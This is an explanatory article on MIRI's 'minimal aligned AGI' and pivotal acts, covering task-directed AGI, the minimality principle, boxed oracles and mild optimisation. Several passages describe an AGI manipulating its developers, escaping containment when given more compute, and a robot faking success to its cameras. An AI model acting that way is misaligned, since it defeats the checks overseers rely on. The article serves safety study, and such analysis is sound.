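# Minimal aligned AGI: the least capable system that could carry out a pivotal act

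## What a minimal aligned AGI is and why MIRI proposed it

A minimal aligned AGI is an artificial general intelligence that reliably does what its developers intend and has only the capabilities it needs to end the danger from other, unaligned AGIs. The idea comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. MIRI thought the first AGI anyone builds should be able to do as little as possible, provided it can still stop anyone else from building an AGI that destroys humanity.

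Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can reason and act across most domains at or above human level. Some people avoid the term because it is so ambiguous, according to *What are the differences between AGI, transformative AI, and superintelligence?*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed a more exact scale, which rates a system by how long a human would need to do the tasks it can do. A "1-second AGI" can recognise objects in an image or answer trivia questions, while a "1-month AGI" can develop new apps and review scientific papers. On a scale like that, a minimal AGI would be at the lowest point where a system could still do the one job its developers need.

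An aligned AI does what its developers intend without catastrophic side effects. Alignment in this sense is a matter of degree and depends on the task. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) asks only for a "pivotally useful AGI" that people can justifiably believe "will not kill literally everyone". He thinks even this is very hard to achieve, though possible in principle. He says people could probably build an aligned system if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice, but they have no such textbook.

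MIRI also believes that the difficulty grows with the system's capabilities. *Minimality principle*, an Arbital page now available on LessWrong, says that "a marginally more powerful AI is marginally more dangerous". Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose a developer has to get each capability right separately, with a 5% chance of a fatal mistake in each. The chance of avoiding any fatal mistake is then about 60% with ten capabilities and about 36% with twenty. Mistakes in a real system would probably not be independent. A flaw in the basic design could affect every capability at once, and leaving some out would then help much less.

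MIRI's case for building any AGI depends on the further belief that several actors will be able to build one at around the same time. Without that belief, the safest course would be to build none. The page on the minimality principle refers to AGIs that follow directly after the first one and could destroy the world "six months later". The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could build an unaligned AGI that destroys humanity. A safe but useless system would not end this period, and a very powerful one would be harder to align than necessary.

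### Where the phrase comes from

Yudkowsky developed the parts of the idea between 2015 and 2017 on Arbital, a wiki with many pages on AI alignment. There he described AGIs that carry out bounded tasks, the rule that the first AGI should do the least dangerous thinking possible, and the "pivotal act", an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. In March 2016 he wrote in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* that MIRI and related organisations had "recently become more interested" in technical work on task-based systems.

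The phrase "minimal aligned AGI" appeared later, in *MIRI's 2017 Fundraiser* (MIRI, 2017), published on 1 December 2017. The post's "Strategic background" section describes eight steps by which the world might reach a good outcome, and step 6 is "Construction of minimal aligned AGI". MIRI's website lists the post under Malo Bourgon's name; he later became the institute's chief executive. The post links to essays by Yudkowsky and clearly draws on his thinking, but there is no evidence that he wrote the phrase.

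The phrase "minimal aligned AGI" did not catch on. A LessWrong reader commented that, as far as they knew, MIRI had used it nowhere else, and asked whether it or "task AGI" was a special case of the other, or whether developers would build a minimal aligned AGI first and have it build a task AGI. Judging by the order of the steps in the post, both terms seem to describe the same system. "Task-directed" refers to the kind of goals it accepts, and "minimal" to how much it can do. MIRI's other wording also varied between versions. The copy that MIRI (2017) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum uses "task-based" instead of "task-directed", and "strategically adequate" instead of "operationally adequate".

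### Reasoning backwards from a good future

MIRI worked out the eight steps backwards. It started from the outcome it wanted, asked how that outcome was most likely to come about, and repeated the question until it reached something people could do today.

Step 1 is a good long-run future for all sentient beings. MIRI thinks people can say very little with confidence about what such a future looks like. Anyone who rushes to lock in one conception of it is likely to make catastrophic mistakes in both choosing the goal and pursuing it. Humanity therefore needs a stable period (step 2) to develop better judgement and to solve the alignment problem in full, including for AGIs that act autonomously. This assumes that extra time would lead to better answers. It also assumes that the people who bring about the stable period would leave the large questions open for everyone else, which no technology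 guarantees.

The stable period requires an end to the acute risk period (step 3). MIRI made this step conditional on AGI having a significant chance of causing an existential catastrophe within the next few decades. If it does, people have to respond under time pressure, before making any decision about the far future. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible has no reason to accept the remaining steps.

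MIRI expected that actors would need some risk-mitigating technology to end the acute risk period (step 4). Bourgon wrote that "a number of plausible future technologies" would serve, but did not name any. The same LessWrong reader asked which ones MIRI had in mind, and guessed at intelligence enhancement and whole brain emulation (running a working copy of a human brain on a computer). This is a serious gap, because "minimal" has no definite meaning until someone names the technology. An AGI that can design better brain scanners might need far less ability than one that has to find and disable every rival project. Step 4 also presupposes that laws and treaties would not be enough without new technology, and the post contains no argument for this.

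Step 5 is to use task-directed AGI to develop the technology. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before anything else that could end the acute risk period. It also expected that, if people can use early AGI systems safely at all, "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks" would be sufficient. The second expectation matters because, if ending the acute risk period meant governing countries or persuading whole populations over decades, a narrow system could not do it, and a developer would gain little by aiming for one. Bourgon worded this step more cautiously than the ones before it. MIRI expected the stable period and the technology to be necessary, but AGI to be only the "likeliest" way to get the technology soon enough. A footnote adds that other paths to a good outcome, though less probable, deserve some of the world's resources.

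The minimal aligned AGI is step 6. MIRI specifies "minimal" because, as noted above, alignment is hard and additional capabilities make it substantially harder. If someone did build such a system, MIRI would expect two things to explain the success. First, an "operationally adequate" project, meaning one with the security, leadership, resources and priorities for the job, would have had a large enough lead over its competitors to spend a substantial amount of time on safety (step 7a). Second, its developers would have understood the system's internal workings while they were building it (step 7b). They would have known which problems each part was working on and how the parts interacted, much as the designers of secure software can explain simply why it has no unforeseen vulnerabilities. Step 7b assumes that AGI-level thinking can be broken down into parts that humans can understand.

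Step 8 is to steer research towards kinds of AGI that developers can understand and align. MIRI thought that, with most designs, leaving alignment until after the system was built would delay developers by years. Combined with step 7a, this means that a project that reaches AGI with a design nobody understands would need a lead of several years just to fix that problem, so developers have to choose a suitable design early, while AGI is still a research problem. MIRI directed its own work at this last step. Its researchers looked for holes and anomalies in the current understanding of reasoning and decision-making, and hoped to share what they learned with leading developers.

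### Two misreadings

Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* after finding that people he talked to had misunderstood the list. At least two of them had taken the eight steps for MIRI's own organisational plan, in which MIRI itself would build the AGI. Bensinger replied that the list describes what MIRI would be "least surprised to see happen in the world" if things go well. MIRI was trying to become less confused about step 8 and to help put AGI developers in a better position to choose their designs. In a separate comment, Bensinger wrote that "MIRI isn't an AGI shop". The newsletter that MIRI (2017) sent out a few days after the fundraiser began may have encouraged the mistake by introducing the list with the words "Actual goals", although it went on to describe "the likeliest sequence of events that could lead to good global outcomes".

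The list describes the most likely sequence of events if things go well, and that condition is easy to overlook. MIRI did not put a probability on success, and even the likeliest good sequence could still be very unlikely to happen.

At least two other people had read "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI". They thought MIRI was telling developers to do the bare minimum of alignment work and then deploy the system immediately, or that it was recommending a weak system as an alternative to a robust one. Bensinger clarified that developers should both make alignment their top priority, "over-engineering" the system for safety, and give it as few capabilities as the job allows. MIRI also added this correction to the fundraiser post under step 6.

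On this view, developers cannot rely on the system's weakness to keep it safe. Bensinger wrote that a good plan should work, or fail safely, even if the system turns out to be a lot smarter than anyone intended. A commenter on the same post asked whether a system would count as a minimal aligned AGI if its developers had worked hard on safety but knew of a remaining flaw, expected it to appear only above a certain level of capability, and kept the system well below that level. The respondent replied that developers who have to lean very much on such a limit with their first AGI are "probably in a really bad state", and had more hope for a system that does not try to solve problems its developers want left alone than for one that tries and fails because it has too little hardware. A hardware limit protects people only if the developers have correctly estimated what the system can do with that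 hardware.

Over-engineering can protect against a system that is much smarter than planned, but Bensinger argued that limiting the system's capabilities is still useful. His reason was that each capability a developer has to align brings extra difficulty and more points of failure, so aiming low "adds a lot of value if your fundamentals are really good".

### Why not build a Sovereign first?

Developers could instead give the first AGI the final goal straight away and let it bring about a good future by itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such an AGI a Sovereign. It "acts autonomously in the pursuit of long-term real-world goals", according to Alignment Forum's *Task AGI*, whereas a task-directed AGI follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort and resources. Yudkowsky's best-known proposal for a Sovereign's goal is coherent extrapolated volition,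 roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. He did not mean it for a first attempt. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents it as a target that a project's members might accept for their second AI, and adds that the first "should probably be a Task AGI".

MIRI seems to have reached this position gradually. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, describes a plan MIRI had around 2013 to build a "world-altering Friendly AI". One commenter on the post recalls that MIRI deliberately switched in about 2016 from designing a Sovereign to designing a minimal AI for science and engineering that would stabilise the world. The commenter is not confident of the date, but it fits Yudkowsky's remark of March 2016. Another commenter, who had spent time with MIRI researchers nearly every week for about a decade, questions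 how far building an AI was ever MIRI's primary plan.

In 2017, MIRI argued for postponing a Sovereign because the developers of the first AGI may have competitors close behind them. To build a Sovereign, they would have to decide what a good future for everyone consists of before those competitors catch up, and they may be unable to revise the decision later. MIRI expected the result of irreversible decisions made under such pressure to be "catastrophically bad". Developers of a task-directed AGI can leave almost all questions about what a good future is unanswered. They need to agree only that nobody should destroy the world in the meantime, and on how to prevent it.

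It is less clear that a bounded task is technically easier to specify. In an instruction like "Do this without undesirable side effects", the meaning of "undesirable" depends on a great deal of what humans value, and a Sovereign's goal might even have the simpler mathematical description. The argument from time pressure does not depend on which is simpler to specify. Even if a Sovereign's goal were simpler, its developers would still have to get it right and working within perhaps a few months or years of learning how to build AGI.

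Postponing the Sovereign answers only some of the objections to MIRI's earlier plan. Wei Dai argues that the plan relied on novel and controversial philosophy about the nature of value, that a small team could not have found every hidden safety problem, and that success would have given a small group world-altering power. A minimal aligned AGI would depend much less on such philosophy. But its developers would still need enough confidence in its safety to switch it on, and if it worked, they would hold world-altering power, at least for a time.

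## Choosing the act: how much capability is enough

MIRI's 2017 account doesn't specify what the minimal AGI would do, so a developer has to decide that first. Arbital's *Pivotal act* treats this choice as the central question for any limited AI. The developer needs a pivotal act that a system could carry out without also having the abilities that would make it much more dangerous to build. Such acts are hard to find because most acts that would matter require general cognitive abilities, and many also require the system to understand much of what people value. It is easy to build a safe system that can't carry out a pivotal act, such as Google Maps.

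### A guarded term

To meet the billion-year standard, a pivotal act must in practice either settle the outcome in humanity's favour or drastically raise the chance of a good one.

Arbital calls "pivotal act" a "guarded" term, meaning that people should keep to its narrow sense because they have strong motives to stretch it. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety, and a researcher knows how to finish a paper on robotic lorries and unemployment but not how to make something smarter than humans safe. The researcher can defend the easier paper by arguing that unemployment slows growth, that slower growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries find an AI arms race harder to avoid. Even if every link is true, the paper would hardly change the outcome, because truckers' jobs are one of very many influences on growth, and growth is one of very many influences on peace. An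 act that adds only a little to a large pool of good things does not count as pivotal.

Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are bad ones. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or another card stops the game. A card that changed the aces left in the deck from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. A card that raised the chance of drawing a red ace from 50% to 51% would be well worth having, but Arbital does not count it as pivotal.

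One critic on LessWrong objected that the term "pivotal act" divides a continuous range of actions into two classes. A nuclear power plant's safety comes mostly from many layers of protection, and very little of it from any single heroic step. A defender of the term replied that many plans sound helpful but would not end the acute risk period, even if people carried out all of them. The critic may well be right about choosing research projects, since ten gains of one percentage point are worth as much as one gain of ten. But switching on a minimal aligned AGI is itself a large risk, which a gain of one point would not justify.

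The word "pivotal" originally covered disasters as well, so an AI that took over the universe and destroyed everything of value counted as a "pivotal event". This caused confusion in discussions of how hard pivotal acts are, because destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it. On 16 November 2021 a contributor, after checking with Yudkowsky, edited the Arbital page so that the term refers only to good outcomes. Bad outcomes became "existential catastrophes", and good and bad outcomes together became "astronomically significant events".

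The definition leaves open how much delay is enough. In the discussion that led to the edit, one participant asked about destroying every chip factory. Another answered that people would rebuild the factories within a generation and be back in the same position. The reply was that ten extra years would matter enormously to anyone who expected a catastrophe within two. Both points are reasonable, and they suggest that a temporary delay is pivotal only if it comes with a plan that can succeed in the time gained. Yudkowsky's own examples avoid this problem because they would delay AGI development for as long as necessary.

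### What falls on each side

Arbital's examples of pivotal acts include preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising, and uploading human researchers and running them at very high speed. In one version, an AGI uploads fifty researchers and runs them 10,000 times faster, so that each does about 27 years of work in a day. They might still fail to solve the alignment problem, but they would no longer be in a race, and without the AGI there would be no uploads. A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is a borderline case, as is a widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120. Arbital's examples of events that are not pivotal include curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis.

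One of the events on the list has since happened. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to a statement quoted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026), he found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

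So far the event fits its place on the list. The alignment problem is still unsolved, and the proof doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AGI. If it helps alignment research, it will be by advancing mathematics in general, and the guarded definition excludes that kind of indirect benefit.

However, the list sorts events, not AI systems, and a system that can bring about a non-pivotal event may also be able to bring about a pivotal one. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the announcement of the proof to a private company producing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Williams also considers the opposite possibility, that this kind of ability does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as maths and coding,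 so an AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. We cannot tell from the proof alone which view is right.

### How an oracle becomes safe and useless

Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* used the same hypothesis years earlier to show what happens when a developer makes a system safe first and looks for a use afterwards. It is an imaginary conversation between Alice, who proposes an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who looks for ways it could go wrong.

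Bob points out that "only answer questions" is a goal that developers could fail to instill correctly. So Alice puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon that sends out its answers over a single radio link. Bob worries that it could influence the radio waves through its own circuits, so Alice runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. It could still manipulate the people who read its answers. Alice decides not to tell it about humans, but Bob thinks it could work out a lot from its own code. She then limits the answers to a few bits and controls their timing.

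Bob asks what anyone could do with a few bits. Alice would ask the AI which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger. But if the AI's goals are wrong, its answer alone could steer the world towards a hostile AI. Alice's last design can only output proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance, within Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics. A separate program checks each proof and reports 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys it.

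Bob agrees that this oracle might be safe but says it is now useless. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He thinks the oracle might advance some fields of mathematics by decades but MIRI's own field by only a week or a month, because most of the work there is thinking of the right theorems. If the oracle could also suggest theorems, it would again have a rich channel for influencing the design of future AIs.

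Alpöge's proof was checked with some of Alice's precautions. The checkers ran on an inert copy, out of reach of any malicious code in the original files. Alice's design would also destroy the proof after checking. Nobody did that here, and most of the proof's value lies in its contents, which mathematicians expect to spend months studying for new ideas.

The dialogue does not prove that every safe system is useless. Bob raises possible problems without saying how probable they are, and Arbital acknowledges that someone may still think of a spectacularly clever use for the oracle. Yudkowsky concludes that developers should say exactly how they intend to use a restricted AI to save the world, because the details often reveal that it is either unsafe or useless. In *Safe but useless*, Yudkowsky (2016) compares such a system to safety scissors, which can still do some damage if they are sharp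 enough to cut paper and cut nothing if their blades are wrapped in foam rubber.

### Putting the trade-off in numbers

The chance that a project succeeds is the product of two others:

P(success) = P(safe) × P(act succeeds | safe)

The second term is the chance that the act works, given that the system is safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AGI capable of uploading researchers has a 0.10 chance of being safe and, if safe, a 0.80 chance of ending the danger. Its overall chance of success is 0.08. A heavily restricted oracle might have a 0.30 chance of being safe but, if safe, only a 0.05 chance of ending the danger, for an overall chance of 0.015. To match the AGI, the oracle would need a chance of about 0.27 of ending the danger once it was safe. A developer should therefore look for the act with the highest product of the two chances, which may not be the act that needs the weakest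 system.

This formula understates the oracle's relative value because it treats a harmless failure as no better than a catastrophe. After a harmless failure, someone else might still end the danger, with probability *r*. With the same figures, the oracle fails harmlessly 28.5% of the time and the stronger system 2% of the time, so humanity's overall chances are 0.015 + 0.285*r* with the oracle and 0.08 + 0.02*r* with the stronger system. The oracle is the better choice if *r* is above about 0.25. MIRI's argument assumes that *r* is low because other projects would follow within months or a few years. Someone who expects governments to use that time well could reasonably prefer the oracle.

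### Melted GPUs and identical strawberries

Yudkowsky usually illustrates the level of capability he has in mind with "burn all GPUs" or "melt all GPUs". GPUs are the chips developers use to train most large AI systems. In *AGI Ruin* he imagines an AGI that builds tiny machines to find and destroy them all, though he says he does not advocate this. The machines would have to work safely worldwide, in a very complicated environment, which makes the task needlessly hard to align. He describes the example as a "mild overestimate" of the power a pivotal act takes.

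He chose an act he would not carry out, because he believes every real candidate is outside the Overton window, the range of policies that the public regards as acceptable. This lets him discuss how powerful the system must be without defending a plan. He has said he has another act in mind, for which the system would be easier to align, but in these discussions he did not say what it was. Nobody else can therefore check how much less capability it would need, and the size of the "minimal" system depends on his judgement.

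Melting the GPUs also might not be enough. Other readers pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the same work, and that engineers could design new chips that the machines would not recognise. One reply was that a project with this much power could take further measures. That may be true, but the act would then be a continuing effort to control computing, and the AGI would have to remain reliable throughout.

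A second example indicates how well aligned the system must be. The task is to safely and reliably put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to the cellular level, though not the molecular level. Doing this would not itself prevent a catastrophe, but a defender of MIRI's plan on LessWrong judged it similar, in both difficulty and kind, to what an AGI would have to do to stop others from destroying the world. It requires technology far beyond what people have now, but very little knowledge of human values. The same writer considered aiming for tasks like this vastly easier than aiming for coherent extrapolated volition, but also more brittle, because safety would depend much more on choosing exactly the right tasks and procedures.

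### Could a weak system be enough?

A weak pivotal act, one that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out, would be the easiest option, but Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that no such act exists. He expects that two years after the leading project can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Those projects will not want to be stopped, and they will be roughly as capable as the leader. If people could stop them without AI, they could do it now instead of waiting for an AGI. So the AI has to do something that people could not work out for themselves. Yudkowsky argues that an AI capable of this is no longer "passively safe", meaning harmless because it is weak, so its safety has to come from its design. He dismisses milder ideas, such as having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, because they would not stop the next project.

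He also relies on the fact that nobody has named a weak pivotal act, even though, he says, people have looked for one. There is little public record of the search. LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* tag lists only thirteen posts, including "Pivotal acts from Math AIs" and "Is this a Pivotal Weak Act? Creating bacteria that decompose metal". People may have looked harder in private or published elsewhere, but a short public list is weak evidence that no weak pivotal act exists.

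An AI that can do what people cannot also might not be dangerous, since it could be far better than any human at one science and poor at everything else. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library* suggests using such a narrow system to help solve alignment or to carry out the pivotal act. Its developers would withhold enough information about the physical world and human biology that it could not plan a takeover, and would use only solutions they could test.

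This might work for a problem that developers can state in isolation and whose solution they can check. It is harder for a technology that has to work in the world, because the facts the system needs for its task may also make it dangerous. A narrow system would also leave people to work out the rest of the act. Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that abilities do not stay narrow, just as a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. If he is wrong about this for advanced science, his argument against weak pivotal acts has a serious gap. The disagreement over the Riemann proof is also about whether abilities stay narrow.

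Human enhancement tests the other half of the argument, the claim that people could already do anything that doesn't require a powerful AI. Arbital counts enhancement as pivotal if the best enhanced people are clearly and significantly smarter than anyone alive today. An expensive treatment that adds five IQ points but doesn't work reliably on people who are already very smart would not count. Researchers might need thirty years to develop the stronger kind on their own, but only ten with the help of weak AI (both figures are invented). Enhancement would then be impossible now but still not require a dangerous system, so the claim does not rule it out. The main difficulty is time. Anyone enhanced before birth would need about two decades to grow up, and would then still have to solve the alignment problem. This is far too slow if competitors are two years behind, but it might be enough if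 governments could hold AGI back for a generation.

A more recent proposal would change people's minds instead of destroying hardware. Otto Barten (2025), in *We should think about the pivotal act again*, argues that burning GPUs has no lasting effect unless someone also stops people from making new ones. Without an explanation, people would rebel, and the AGI would have to suppress them forever. Barten, whose organisation, the Existential Risk Observatory, informs the public about the dangers of AI, proposes a "gentle foom" instead ("foom" is slang for an AI's very rapid rise to superintelligence). An aligned superintelligence would demonstrate its abilities without harming anyone, explain the danger and what people could do about it, and switch itself off. People would then decide for themselves whether to regulate AI and hardware.

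Barten has identified an omission, since a ban on GPUs needs continuing enforcement. His "forever" is probably an overstatement, because MIRI wanted the stable period to last only until people had fully solved alignment, though that could still take decades. His own proposal needs an aligned superintelligence, so it is not a weak pivotal act. But it requires less of that system than melting every GPU would, and so might raise P(safe). P(act succeeds | safe) would then depend on how people responded to the warning. Once the AI had switched itself off, a single well-equipped project that ignored the warning could still build the next one, unless governments had by then agreed on rules and could enforce them.

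## Building no more than the act requires

After choosing an act, developers still have to decide how the AGI should carry it out. Yudkowsky's minimality principle is a rule for choosing between plans that would all work. He ranks them by how dangerous the AGI's thinking would have to be, not by how risky the physical steps look.

These two rankings can differ. Suppose that under one plan the AGI designs machines that handle toxic chemicals, and under another it writes speeches that persuade every government to close its AI laboratories. By Yudkowsky's rule, the speeches may well be the more dangerous plan, even though the machines look more frightening. An AGI could design the machines while knowing almost nothing about people, but to write the speeches it would need a detailed understanding of how to change minds, which it could also use on its own developers.

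The rule also applies to the AGI's own thinking. If a kind of thought is dangerous but sometimes necessary, the AGI should think it as rarely as possible. The principle's page, now on LessWrong, gives the example of an AGI that looks for ways to achieve a goal "using strategies from across every possible domain". An AGI that is designing a brain scanner and searches only within optics will find better lenses. If it searches everything it knows, it may also find that it could break into a supplier's computers or mislead the engineer who approves its budget. Developers might therefore want a design in which the AGI searches only one domain for routine work. Wider searches would be rare and visible to the programmers, who would have to permit each one and check the results before the AGI continued.

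This proposal has two difficulties. Domains overlap, and an AGI that decides which domain a problem belongs to has already done some thinking across all of them. The programmers must also be able to recognise a wide search when they look inside the system.

### Orders that come to an end

A task-directed AGI applies the principle to its goals. According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, the AGI's preference for an outcome must not keep rising as it puts in more effort. An AGI scored on the number of pink cars in the universe can always improve its score with another pink car, whereas one that scores 1 if a particular car is pink and 0 otherwise can finish.

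A bounded score is not enough, however, because an AGI that is 99% sure the car is pink can still raise its expected score from 0.99 to 0.999 by building better sensors, and then to 0.9999 by posting guards. Telling it to accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95 would not fix this, because "turn myself into a system that maximises the score" is also a plan and easily passes that test. Yudkowsky therefore asks for "mild optimisation", in which the AGI does the job fairly well, stops, and does not approve of building other systems that try harder. This was an open problem when he wrote about it in 2016.

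His test case is an AGI that people can safely ask to paint all the cars on Earth pink, and that does only this. An AGI given this task could go wrong by painting everything pink to be sure of not missing a car, or by releasing tiny machines that keep copying themselves after the last car is painted. One possible remedy is "low impact". A big impact may be simpler to define than a bad one, which depends on much of what people value, and an AGI that avoids all big impacts, or asks about them first, would avoid the big bad ones too. But the AGI might still freeze everything within reach so that nothing changes, or alter people's brains so that nobody notices the new colour. An AGI that tries as hard as possible to minimise its impact is also not optimising mildly, so it needs both low impact and mild optimisation.

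The AGI should also ask its users when an order is ambiguous. Suppose someone trains it to recognise camouflaged tanks, but every photograph of tanks was taken on a sunny day and every photograph of empty forest on a cloudy one. It should notice that "sunny day" fits the examples as well as "tank" does, and ask which the user meant. It should also ask before it develops a new technology or takes control of new resources. Its abort button has to stop both the AGI and any machines it has released.

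Because the orders are bounded, developers can also limit the AGI's power. A Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could, while a task-directed AGI needs only enough ability for its tasks. Arbital lists several restricted types. Oracles, such as the provability oracle, only answer questions. A "known-algorithm" AI modifies itself little or not at all, so its developers still know how it works. A "behaviorist genie" ("genie" is Bostrom's word for a task-directed AGI) understands matter very well but models human minds as little as possible.

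According to Arbital, aiming for a task-directed AGI might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Yudkowsky advises researchers to think about Sovereigns first, because they are then more likely to list all the problems and can check afterwards which ones a task-directed design really makes easier.

### One system or two stages

"Task-directed" describes an AGI's goals and "minimal" describes its capabilities, so developers could give a bounded goal to a very powerful AGI or an open-ended goal to a weak one. The minimality principle is a reason to limit both goals and capabilities, because a bounded goal gives the AGI less reason to think dangerous thoughts and having fewer capabilities makes it less able to think them.

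MIRI never explained how "minimal aligned AGI" relates to "task-directed AGI". Issa Rice, the reader who asked whether the terms meant one system or two, pointed out that if they meant two, MIRI would have moved from a one-step plan (build a Sovereign) to a two-step plan (build a task-directed AGI first) and then to a three-step plan that starts with a minimal aligned AGI. Rice asked why there should be three steps and not two or four, and added that MIRI had not explained even the first change. Bensinger had answered an earlier question from Rice in the comments on *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, saying that some of these topics were sensitive and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to word its thoughts in a way it felt comfortable publishing. Those comments contain no reply to the question about the two kinds of AGI.

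The wording of the 2017 post supports the single-system reading. MIRI wrote that technological development by task-directed systems "requires" a minimal aligned AGI, and did not mention one system building another. A separate first stage would also conflict with the minimality principle, because the first AGI would need to be able to design AGIs, which is not a minimal capability.

### How much fewer capabilities would help

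In the earlier invented example, the chance of avoiding a fatal mistake is 60% with ten capabilities (0.95¹⁰) and 36% with twenty (0.95²⁰). These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that developers have nothing else to get right.

Suppose instead that all the capabilities depend on a shared core, and that developers have only a 30% chance of making the core safe. Their overall chance of success is then 0.3 × 0.60 = 18% with ten capabilities and 0.3 × 0.36 = 11% with twenty. Leaving out ten capabilities still improves the chance by two thirds, but the gain is only 7 percentage points instead of 24. It would be close to zero if the core were almost certain to fail, which may be why Bensinger said that aiming low adds a lot of value if the fundamentals are good.

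Yudkowsky thought it more than 50% likely that a Sovereign is a lot harder to build than a task-directed AGI. But he gave some probability to the case where nearly all the difficulty lies in problems they share, such as getting an AGI to do anything its developers specify. A Sovereign would then be only 1% harder to build, so limiting the AGI to tasks would hardly matter.

The figures that assume independence could also underestimate the benefit of minimality. If danger comes from combinations of capabilities, the risk depends on the number of pairs, which grows from 45 with ten capabilities to 190 with twenty. If each pair has a 0.5% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance of avoiding all of them falls from about 80% to 39%. The example of the search across domains suggests that combinations matter, since knowledge of lenses and knowledge of people are each less dangerous alone. All these probabilities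 are invented. The argument for minimality is much stronger if the danger comes mainly from added capabilities than from the core.

### Asking people or predicting them

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued on Arbital that constant human instruction takes a lot of work and adds little safety. A task-directed AGI needs people for every medium- or long-term decision. Those people would soon need advice from other AI systems, which would also need people to make decisions, so the human work could grow exponentially and not just by a factor of 100.

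Christiano preferred an AI that predicts what its users would say. His thought experiment takes a task-directed AGI that is safe when people are involved and has it consult a person only occasionally. The rest of the time, it predicts the person's answer and acts on it. Christiano claimed that the new system will not fail catastrophically unless it makes a wrong prediction or the original system would have failed too. He added that if the users behave sensibly, only an obviously and badly wrong prediction could cause such a failure. Users would not knowingly give an order that gets them killed, and an AI can predict this without a subtle grasp of human values. He set aside one exception, an AI that believes it is in a simulation in which a hostile superintelligence is about to replace its user.

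Yudkowsky mostly accepted the first claim, but he doubted that the AGIs people ought to build could predict well enough at the most critical moments. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into but the AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, so the AI predicts that the person will say "red" for the tenth, but it contains white balls. The prediction is reasonable given the AI's data, but anyone who can see the balls knows it is wrong. He thought some questions about human values might be like the tenth barrel.

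Yudkowsky also imagined an important remark that users make in about one round of orders out of a hundred. An AI that always acts on the most likely prediction might never take the remark into account, because in any given round users probably won't make it. He expected Christiano to reply that a good predictor would notice that the remark hadn't come up for a long time. The AI could also draw its predictions at random with the right probabilities. The remark would then come up at least once in a hundred rounds about 63% of the time, which is an improvement but still inadequate if leaving it out is catastrophic.

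Yudkowsky also thought an AGI could probably learn to make a burrito without needless side effects, and to report any large effects it expected, much more easily than it could learn to predict people in full. Christiano doubted that anyone could define harm for an AI without having it predict what users would call harmful. The minimality principle favours Yudkowsky's approach, because predicting people is a capability that a behaviorist genie is meant to mostly do without. But if Christiano is right that the AGI needs that capability to avoid harm, leaving it out only makes the system worse.

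Christiano wanted to treat most problems of this kind as learning problems and find out by experiment which were hard. Yudkowsky did not object to trying both approaches, but he feared that the experiments would not test the part that mattered until it was too late. A commenter recalled a case that the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn had described. Her team trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot and then to produce what it recognised as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position that made it look to the cameras as if it were inside. The team fixed this by giving the robot information about the position of its joints. Learning had produced the wrong goal, and the researchers could correct it with a little more data only because they could see the mistake and try again.

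### Does general intelligence come in small amounts?

A commenter on Bensinger's post doubted that a minimal general intelligence is possible, and compared it to a "minimal" arithmetician. Someone who understands arithmetic can build a machine that does it perfectly, but without that understanding the machine will be hopeless. If intelligence also depends on one simple algorithm, the first AGI might already be as capable as an AGI can be.

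AI has not developed like this so far. OpenAI's general models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 improved in many steps over several years. The comparison with arithmetic is also weaker than it looks, since a calculator with an eight-digit display adds perfectly but is no use for a large bank's accounts. That limit comes from the calculator's hardware, though, and the replies to *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* warn developers not to rely on limits of that kind. An AGI that searches for a way to escape and fails for lack of computing power may succeed when given more.

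### Limits on AI in 2026

Leading developers compete to make general models more capable, so none of their systems directly tests MIRI's plan. The developers' safety arguments still depend partly on limited capability. In August 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at the AI evaluation organisation METR, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. Their review was fairly brief and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report.

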